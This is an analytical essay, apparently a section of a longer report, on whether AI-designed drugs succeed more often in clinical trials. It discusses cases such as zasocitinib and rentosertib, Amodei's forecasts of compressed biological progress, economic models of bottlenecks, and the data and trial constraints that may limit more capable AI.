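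Supporters also argue for leaving out drugs that were stopped for strategic or operational reasons. According to TMTPost, that was true of four of the six drugs that stopped in Phase II, while the other two stopped because of poor results. Leaving out those four gives four successes in six, or 67%. But the industry's rate includes drugs that companies dropped for such reasons, so it would have to be recalculated in the same way. Companies also have an incentive to blame a change of strategy when they drop a disappointing drug.

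*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, gives the usual explanation for the gap between the phases. AI seems good at making well-behaved molecules, but it does not yet predict whether acting on a target will help patients. PitchBook's analysts instead suggested that the high Phase I rate might reflect better choice of targets, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. That is unlikely, because a drug can pass Phase I even if its target has nothing to do with the disease. Their Phase II figure is also based on ten completed trials, probably the same ten.

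The Phase I advantage may also have causes other than better molecules. A drug for a familiar target is less likely to have unexpected side effects, because earlier drugs have already shown what blocking that target does. A start-up with only two drugs will also take almost any safe one into Phase II, whereas a large company may drop a safe drug because it has better ones.

Newer figures from IQVIA deal with the last of these problems by comparing small companies' AI-enabled programmes with small companies' other programmes. Roland reports that the AI-enabled programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above that of the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few AI programmes had finished Phase III to analyse. IQVIA checked that each programme had involved AI, which made the sample more reliable but small. In most of these programmes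 AI designed a molecule for a target that was already known, so the Phase I advantage could still come partly from safer targets.

AI drugs have passed Phase I more often than other drugs and Phase II at the same rate, so a larger share of them gets through both stages. According to Santoro, the Boston Consulting Group estimated that an AI drug's chance of reaching the market would roughly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%, if AI drugs passed Phase III at the historical rate. Nearly all of that gain would come from Phase I, where failures cost the least.

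If the industry's Phase II success rate is 28% and the true rate for AI drugs is 40%, a study would need about 115 completed trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had doubled the rate to 56%, about 22 would be enough. The ten trials of 2024 were too few to reliably detect even a doubling. The samples also aren't random, because companies decide which of their drugs to describe as AI-designed and may be quicker to do so when a drug is going well.

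### Better molecules for known targets

Among drugs designed with AI, zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is the furthest along in the United States. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays signals between immune cells. People who inherit a less active form of TYK2 are less likely to develop psoriasis, and Bristol-Myers Squibb had already won approval in 2022 for deucravacitinib, which also blocks TYK2, so there was little doubt that TYK2 was a good target. The hard part was blocking it without also blocking closely related enzymes, which can cause side effects.

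The US company Nimbus Therapeutics used machine learning and physics-based simulation, a descendant of the computer-aided methods of the 1980s, to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, bought the resulting drug, zasocitinib, in 2023 for $4 billion upfront. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. In deucravacitinib's own trials, the figure was 50% to 54%. This suggests that zasocitinib may be better, though comparisons between separate trials are rough. The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

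If the drug wins approval, many people will call it the first AI-designed medicine. Peter Tummino, president of research at Nimbus, which identified the compound in 2020, has said that this is "not the term I would use," AIAIAI.FYI reports.

GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from the US company Generate Biomedicines, follows the same plan. It blocks TSLP, an immune signal that an approved antibody, tezepelumab, already targets. Generate used AI to make its version bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection every six months instead of every four weeks. The company plans to enrol 786 people in each of two Phase III trials, and the main results are expected in late 2028 or early 2029, according to the trial registry. Patients would value fewer injections, but success would be little evidence that AI can find new ways of treating asthma.

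Drugs designed with good software can still be unsafe. Schrödinger, whose simulation software Nimbus used, stopped developing its own leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Targets that software chose

Rentosertib is the best evidence that AI can find a new drug target as well as a molecule. Insilico's software compared tissue data and picked out an enzyme called TNIK as a possible driver of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Cancer researchers had already made TNIK inhibitors, but one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked the enzyme to fibrosis. Generative models then designed the drug, and chemists found it after making fewer than 80 molecules.

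Xu and colleagues reported the Phase IIa trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about equally common in all groups, though some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

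| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

The difference between the groups is 119 ml. Combining the two intervals gives a rough margin of

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml

either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The trial is encouraging, but chance could still explain the result.

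The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. In the main trials of nintedanib, an approved treatment, patients on the drug lost about 115 ml of lung capacity a year, while those on a placebo lost 200 to 240 ml. Nintedanib slowed the damage without reversing it. A drug that restores lung capacity would be a major advance, but large effects seen in small trials tend to be overestimates.

A much better test is under way in a Phase III trial, whose first patients took rentosertib or a placebo on 10 September 2026. The researchers plan to enrol 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China and compare how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. The trial is expected to finish in October 2029, according to its registry entry. Insilico announced its candidate in February 2021, so the trials and the gaps between them will have taken more than eight and a half years by then. By Santoro's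 figures, AI saved between two and a half and four and a half years before the announcement.

Verge Genomics, a Californian company, also used software to choose a target. The software analysed nerve tissue from people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and picked an enzyme called PIKfyve. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) says the resulting drug, VRG50635, never got past an early trial and was one of the field's high-profile setbacks. Verge had used data from patients instead of mice, as critics of the usual disease models recommend. But changes in diseased tissue may be effects of the disease rather than causes, and genetic studies had not established that PIKfyve causes ALS.

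BenevolentAI's first drug of its own, BEN-2293, was a cream for eczema. The company had used its software to identify a family of receptors that seemed to be involved in both itching and inflammation. In April 2023 it announced that the cream was safe in a Phase IIa trial but reduced neither symptom more than a placebo did. Within weeks it planned to cut up to 180 jobs, about half its staff. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, links a later cut of 30% to the drug's failure. BenevolentAI joined the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2022, valued at about €1.5 billion, and left in 2025 to merge with a private company.

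Recursion looked for drugs by their effect on cells, without choosing a target, a method called phenotypic screening. Constantin, who worked there, describes the process in *AI for Bio*. The company made cells with the same fault as patients with a genetic disease, photographed them through microscopes, and used software to find compounds that made the cells look healthy again.

REC-994, the company's lead drug, came from this approach. Recursion tested this existing compound against cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. In September 2024 a Phase II trial of 62 patients found it safe, and brain scans showed signs that the highest dose might be shrinking the clusters. Longer follow-up did not confirm this. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, along with drugs for a rare inherited tumour disease and for a gut infection. The screen was fast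 and its results were repeatable, but nobody knew how well a drug's ability to make cells in a dish look healthy predicted whether it would help patients.

### What became of the companies

Exscientia's DSP-1181, which took less than 12 months to design, did not get past Phase I. Its developers dropped it despite favourable safety results, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Exscientia then stopped developing a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. Recursion took over Exscientia in a $688 million merger, according to Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. Atomwise, another early AI company, changed its strategy after disappointing attempts to turn its discoveries into medicines, according to Timmerman Report's *Rebooting AI in Drug Discovery on the Slope of Enlightenment*.

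Santoro points out that most of these companies have existed for barely as long as it takes to develop one drug. Conventional start-ups with two or three early drugs usually fail too. But the AI companies had raised money by claiming they would fail less often, and they could not show that they did.

Investors are still backing AI drug discovery. Insilico raised about $293 million when it listed in Hong Kong in December 2025, and in 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to pay it up to $2.75 billion, of which $115 million was guaranteed. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025 and another $5 billion on 17 November 2026, partly to take its drugs towards clinical trials. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have Isomorphic's first drugs in trials by the end of that year. MedCity News reports that the company has since moved the date to the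 end of 2026. Isomorphic and its partners have reported good laboratory results, but these cannot show whether its drugs work in patients.

### "Disappointingly limited"

Bender, Scannell, Shaywitz and their co-authors called the evidence that AI has made a difference to patients "disappointingly limited" in their August 2026 article comparing improvements at each stage of development. Shaywitz compares the situation with the economist Robert Solow's remark in the 1980s that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

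They attribute this to researchers using AI where data are plentiful. Public databases contain more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market. A model therefore has far more examples of binding than of success in patients. They also object to how developers test their models. Two models can have the same average accuracy, yet one may be better at spotting the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting bad ones. It matters whether a model changes a decision, such as which compound a team takes forward, but standard benchmarks do not measure that.

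The criticism is fair, but the lack of productivity gains is weak evidence that AI does not work, because in the 2024 analysis AI drugs made up about 1% of drugs in trials. Even if they had been twice as likely to succeed as other drugs, the industry's total approvals would have risen by only about 1%.

The main defence of AI is that the clinical results so far come from older tools. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico had its lung drug by early 2021, months before DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2. Constantin recalls that in about 2016 Recursion was only beginning to switch from models that used hand-chosen features to deep learning, in which the network learns its own features. She thinks large models trained on huge biological datasets may have brought a major advance since then. If she is right, the failures of REC-994 and DSP-1181 are weak evidence about what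 current models can do.

Bender and his colleagues reply that drug development is indeed slow, but that many of AI's supporters had promised to make it much faster. This is a good answer to the promises of the 2010s, but it does not address the narrower point that nobody has yet tested drugs from current models in patients. One weakness of that defence is that the newest tools are best at predicting how molecules and proteins fit together, and poor binding does not seem to be why BenevolentAI's cream and Recursion's brain drug failed. Better binding would have helped those projects only if they had targeted the right biology.

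The delay also spans several generations of software. Suppose a company began a project when AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, and each stage takes as long as in Sertkaya's model. After 31 months of non-clinical work, Phase I would begin in December 2026, about when Isomorphic now plans its first trials. Phase II would begin 17 months later and last 34 months, so the first real evidence of whether the drug helps patients would arrive in early 2031.

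## Would the same bottlenecks hold back far more capable AI?

The software behind the AI drugs now in trials did one or two jobs, such as designing a molecule or picking a target. Systems at the end of 2026 can do far more, and can work on a task for hours or days with little supervision. In February Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced partnerships with two large US research institutes. Fortune (2026) reports the hope that such agents will take over much of the analysis, coordination and experimentation that slows laboratories down. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. In December one of Anthropic's models found the argument that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics,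 according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, expects the successors of these systems to avoid most of the limits that offset the gains from earlier tools. Many economists and drug researchers expect the same limits to hold them back.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei forecasts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI lets biology make the progress that biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, works alone for weeks and can direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

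Amodei pictures far more capable AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, carries them out through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. Sceptical biologists usually picture AI analysing data that people have collected, in which case bad data would limit it.

He then estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, cheap DNA sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many came from small, neglected projects, and scientists could have made some of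 them years earlier. Most do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. He writes that scientists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. But in the 1980s they had seen only odd repeated sequences. They recognised these as part of an immune system around 2005, when enough viral genomes were available to show that the stretches between the repeats matched viruses. The editing tool followed in 2012. Most of the delay came from missing data, which more intelligence alone would not have supplied.

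Amodei also assumes that the rest of medicine mostly follows from these discoveries, which is the least supported step. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023, eleven years after the tool appeared. It treats sickle cell disease, whose genetic cause scientists had known since the 1950s. DNA sequencing is also on his list, and the number of drugs developed per dollar kept falling while the cost of sequencing collapsed.

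His forecast for cancer goes beyond his own arithmetic. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades and infers that people would eliminate most cancer this century without AI. A century of such falls leaves

0.98^100 = 0.13

or 13% of the original rate. To reach the 95% reduction he thinks possible, the same pace would take about 148 years. Part of the past fall also came from people giving up smoking, which better drugs cannot repeat.

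Amodei expects several bottlenecks to hold AI back heavily at first: the time that experiments on cells and animals take, missing data, the complexity of living things, laws, human habits and physics. He thinks AI will later find ways around many of them, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. But he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time.

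### What he has added since

In early 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. Around the same time, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his hunch was one to three years. He was more cautious about what would follow, saying that it took a year and a half to get Covid-19 vaccines to everyone and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine.

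Amodei's public claims grew stronger during the year. In September he said that curing most diseases within five to ten years sounded hard but was possible if AI were used at every step of biomedical research, according to Jiemian News's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) ("AI could 'cure most diseases' within ten years"). In a video that Anthropic released for prospective investors on 10 November, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in that time impossible.

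The promises in the video go further than those in Amodei's 2024 essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist, thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and listed heart disease among conditions that would get better treatment. The video's timeline is also tighter. If powerful AI arrives between 2027 and 2029, the essay's five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2039, while a decade from the video ends in 2036.

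### When the slowest step sets the pace

Economists have a standard way to describe work made up of several steps. Let A be the amount of work that AI can speed up, such as reading, designing and planning, and B the rest, such as growing cells and following patients. Count today's amount of each as 1. Output is then

Y = [s × A^ρ + (1 − s) × B^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where s is the weight of A, equal to its share of today's costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. When σ is above 1, a company can largely replace B with A. When σ is below 1 the two are complements, like the engine and wheels of a car, and extra engines soon stop helping.

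Suppose the two kinds of work have equal weight and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and a thousandfold increase in A gives

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 ÷ 1) = 2.0

The table gives the output for other values, with B unchanged.

| Increase in A | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.26 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.26 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.0 | No limit | No limit |

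When σ is below 1, the size of the improvement hardly matters. The earlier calculation that instant discovery would make drug development only 1.7 times as fast follows from this formula with σ at 0.5 and s at 5/12. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI and argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve could hold back growth even if machines did everything else. Daron Acemoglu left faster science out of his 2024 estimate of AI's economic effects because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years.

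The same formula shows what a tenfold speed-up would require. With σ at 0.5, AI that sped up 90% of the work would approach a tenfold gain only if it did that work infinitely fast. If it sped up 95% of the work, doing it 19 times as fast would be enough:

1 ÷ (0.95 ÷ 19 + 0.05) = 10

This is why Amodei insists that AI would do nearly everything biologists do. He could accept the formula and still keep his forecast if s is close to 1 or if AI can raise σ by redesigning the slow steps.

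Good judgment is already a partial substitute for trials, because a company that picks better drugs needs fewer of them. The cost figures used earlier put a limit on this gain. With Chancellor's success rates and Sertkaya's costs, one approval costs $735 million in cash, failures included, and one drug that never fails costs $173 million. An AI that knew in advance which drugs would work would therefore yield

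735 ÷ 173 ≈ 4.2

times as many drugs per dollar with trials exactly as they are now. That would be an enormous advance, worth a little over two of the nearly seven halvings since 1950. Anything beyond it would have to come from cheaper trials, larger budgets or drugs that each do more good. Amodei expects all three to some degree, and his forecast concerns health rather than the number of drugs.

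### Work piling up at the next step

If the steps are complements, speeding up early work should leave a growing queue at the later ones. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, found signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

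A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month does better to choose them from a hundred than from twenty, but the extra ideas add little if it can't predict well which are promising. The survey records what scientists believe about their own work, so it is better evidence that a queue of untested ideas exists than of how much it holds back research.

The drug industry has a similar queue of candidates waiting to be tested. Ben Liu, who runs a company that uses AI in clinical development, once offered an academic drug candidate to a large firm. The firm replied, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute," according to The Century of Biology. Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, likewise argues that a shortage of candidates is not what holds up new treatments. But "good" here means that a drug looked good in the laboratory. The firm was short of money partly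 because it didn't know which of its candidates would work in patients. If it had known, it could have raised the money to test them.

Companies respond to that shortage by crowding onto targets that others have already proved. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) counted about 13,600 pairings of a drug with a target in laboratories and trials. About a quarter of them involved just 37 targets, which works out at

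13,600 × 0.25 ÷ 37 ≈ 92 drugs per target

A May post on LifeSciVC (2025), a biotechnology investor's blog, counted more than 200 obesity programmes based on GLP-1 and more than 300 cancer programmes against PD-1, the brake on immune cells that Keytruda releases, or its partner PD-L1. It also counted more than 150 programmes each against CD19, a marker on certain immune cells, and KRAS, a protein that drives many pancreatic cancers.

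Meanwhile, the number of new targets that companies began testing fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, even though venture capitalists had tripled their early- and mid-stage investment over the decade. L.E.K. Consulting suggests that investors have become more cautious. The fall came before the newest AI models, so they cannot have caused it, but they could make it worse. A tool that designs a molecule for any known target in weeks also makes it cheaper to develop a 93rd drug against the same target. Patients gain from the competition through better versions and perhaps lower prices, but less than they would from a treatment for a disease that has none.

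About half the drugs that the FDA approved in the first nine and a half months of 2026 had new mechanisms, but companies chose those targets ten or more years ago. If they keep testing so few new targets, the effect on approvals will appear in the 2030s.

### What nobody has measured

Daphne Koller, who taught machine learning at Stanford before founding the drug company insitro, expects AI to transform human health eventually. But in an August 2026 essay that Shaywitz discusses, "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands", she argues that people who expect rapid cures wrongly assume scientists understand human biology well enough for a clever AI to find cures in what they already know.

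She divides the work into three tasks: finding a mechanism that drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and proving that the drug helps patients. Most of AI's visible progress has been in making the drug, but she argues that the drug is often aimed at the wrong mechanism.

Koller attributes the uneven progress to the speed of feedback. AI improves quickly when it can try, fail and try again. Code runs or fails within seconds, and software can check a mathematical proof. Learning whether an Alzheimer's drug works may take years and many millions of dollars, and the result applies only to that drug.

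She also argues that the amount of biological data is a poor guide to its usefulness. Tahoe-100M, a collection released in 2025, records gene activity in 100 million cells that scientists had treated with about 1,100 compounds. All of them came from 50 lines of cancer cells. Suppose instead that researchers wanted to switch off each of the 20,000 human genes in each of 400 types of cell, and needed 100 cells to measure each effect:

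20,000 × 400 × 100 = 800 million cells

That leaves out disease, dose, timing and combinations. Switching off every possible pair of genes in a single type of cell would take about 20 billion more. Animals often resemble people least in the diseases with the fewest treatments, so measurements from mice cannot fill the gap as the proteins of other species did for AlphaFold.

"We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines," Koller writes. She recommends models of particular diseases built on new human measurements. Her company, insitro, does this work, so she gains if others accept the argument. Fidji Simo, a co-founder of ChronicleBio, which collects such data, makes a similar case in Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*. She expects the fastest progress in cancer, because decades of spending have produced large collections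 of tumour genomes, images and patient records. Amodei thinks cancer is probably the hardest of the major diseases to eliminate completely. Both may be right, since survival could improve quickly while the most adaptable tumours persist.

Better measurements may also require new instruments. Plesa (2026) points out in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* that the best way to study a white blood cell chasing bacteria is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once. Existing methods can be fast, keep the cell alive or measure many things at once, but none does all three. More data of the same kind would not show how the cell makes its decisions.

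Amodei largely agrees with this diagnosis, writing that biology lacks clear data and that new measuring tools drive most of its progress. He differs from Koller over how soon AI could supply what is missing. If AI invents better instruments at ten times the present rate, the data could follow within years. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, is sceptical because some of the data can accumulate only as fast as people age. That objection is strongest for diseases that take decades to develop and weak for infections.

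### Models of cells and of patients

Many researchers hope to replace some experiments with a "virtual cell". Given the activity of each gene in a cell and a proposed change, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug, this model predicts the resulting gene activity. Koller's missing map would matter less if a model could fill in the parts that nobody had measured. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, calls predicting these changes in gene activity the cell perturbation prediction problem and considers solving it the key to finding drug targets.

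In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods for predicting the effects of changing gene activity. They used an experiment in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. None did better than adding the effects of the two individual genes. For genes that the models had never seen changed, none consistently did better than a basic linear formula.

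The same year, the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, released a model called State, trained on experiments covering more than 100 million cells. Arc reported that on large datasets State was more than 30% better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different changes. More data of the right kind therefore seems to help, as both Koller and the optimists would expect. Aviv Regev, who leads early research at the drug company Genentech, told Nuwer (2026), in *Aviv Regev*, that the next step is for models to guide the choice of new experiments, whose results will gradually improve the models.

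Even a perfect model of a cell in a dish would not make the hardest prediction, which is how a whole person will respond to a drug. Recursion found compounds that made diseased cells look healthy, but its lead drug showed no lasting benefit in patients. Predicting a person's response requires results from people, and Teslo notes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals. She wants many more small early trials, partly to train the models, and observes that a cycle of models and trials informing each other can move only as fast as the trials.

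AI can help choose targets without a model of the whole body. Microsoft's podcast *How AI will accelerate biomedical research and discovery* discusses a new ALS target that Insitro identified with machine learning. Nobody yet knows whether acting on that target helps patients. Shaywitz says that human genetics, a good laboratory model or a pattern that AI finds in patient records might predict a drug's benefit even if nobody could explain why.

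Current tools already shorten companies' search for molecules. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026) reports that his company, Nimbus, built a model in nine days to fix a design problem that could have made a drug dangerous to the heart. Coding agents also rewrote a large piece of its chemistry software in about a week, which might once have taken months. But he thinks better decisions about which molecules to advance could matter more than speed.

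### Could trials take one year?

Amodei argues that most clinical trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so trials have to be large and decisions about side effects are hard. He says drugs that work very well are approved much faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines were. Teslo quotes him suggesting to Patel that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year.

The one-year figure carries much of the forecast. If trials and review still take seven years, a decade allows one full attempt at each disease. If they take a year, it allows several, each learning from the last. Companies can partly replace successive attempts with simultaneous ones. With today's 6.7% chance of approval, the probability that at least one of ten independent candidates succeeds is

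1 − 0.933^10 = 0.50

and with thirty it is 88%. But candidates for the same disease often share a mistaken idea, as many Alzheimer's drugs may have, and then they fail together. Thirty programmes also need thirty sets of patients.

Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to prove it. Her example is osteoporosis, the thinning of bones with age. Researchers have an excellent test for osteoporosis drugs in rats without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

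Osteoporosis is an imperfect test of his claim, because cheap drugs already prevent many fractures, which makes any further improvement small and hard to detect. For a drug with a huge effect, the arithmetic favours Amodei. By the formula used earlier for heart attacks, the number of fractures needed to detect a drug that prevents nine-tenths of them is

42 ÷ (ln 0.1)² ≈ 8

If 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, a trial with 500 patients in each group would reach eight fractures in about nine months.

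Such a trial would provide little evidence about safety. If none of the 500 people on the drug suffers a particular harm, the harm could still affect up to about 0.6% of people who take it. Patients dying of cancer might accept that risk, but healthy people taking a pill for decades to prevent fractures might not. To rule out a harm that affects more than one in 10,000, about 30,000 people would have to take the drug without any of them suffering it.

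Trials can also take years when a disease develops slowly. In Alzheimer's, damage begins ten or more years before the first symptoms. People who fall ill early in a prevention trial would already have had damage when they joined, so even a perfect drug might show no benefit for years. Teslo expects investment to favour diseases where trials give quick results, as it already does. She cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts early markers of benefit, attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours, where it accepts them about half the time.

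A marker that reliably predicted the later outcome would remove much of the wait. Amodei thinks reliable markers of ageing may be what researchers most need to lengthen human life, and AI could search for them. Teslo agrees that AI can help, but describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as such a marker for osteoporosis drugs. Data from past trials were scattered among companies, none had much reason to pay for a marker that its rivals could also use, and the FDA's procedure was long and unclear. These problems, rather than the science, were the obstacle. An AI could have done the analysis quickly, but only after the companies agreed to share their data.
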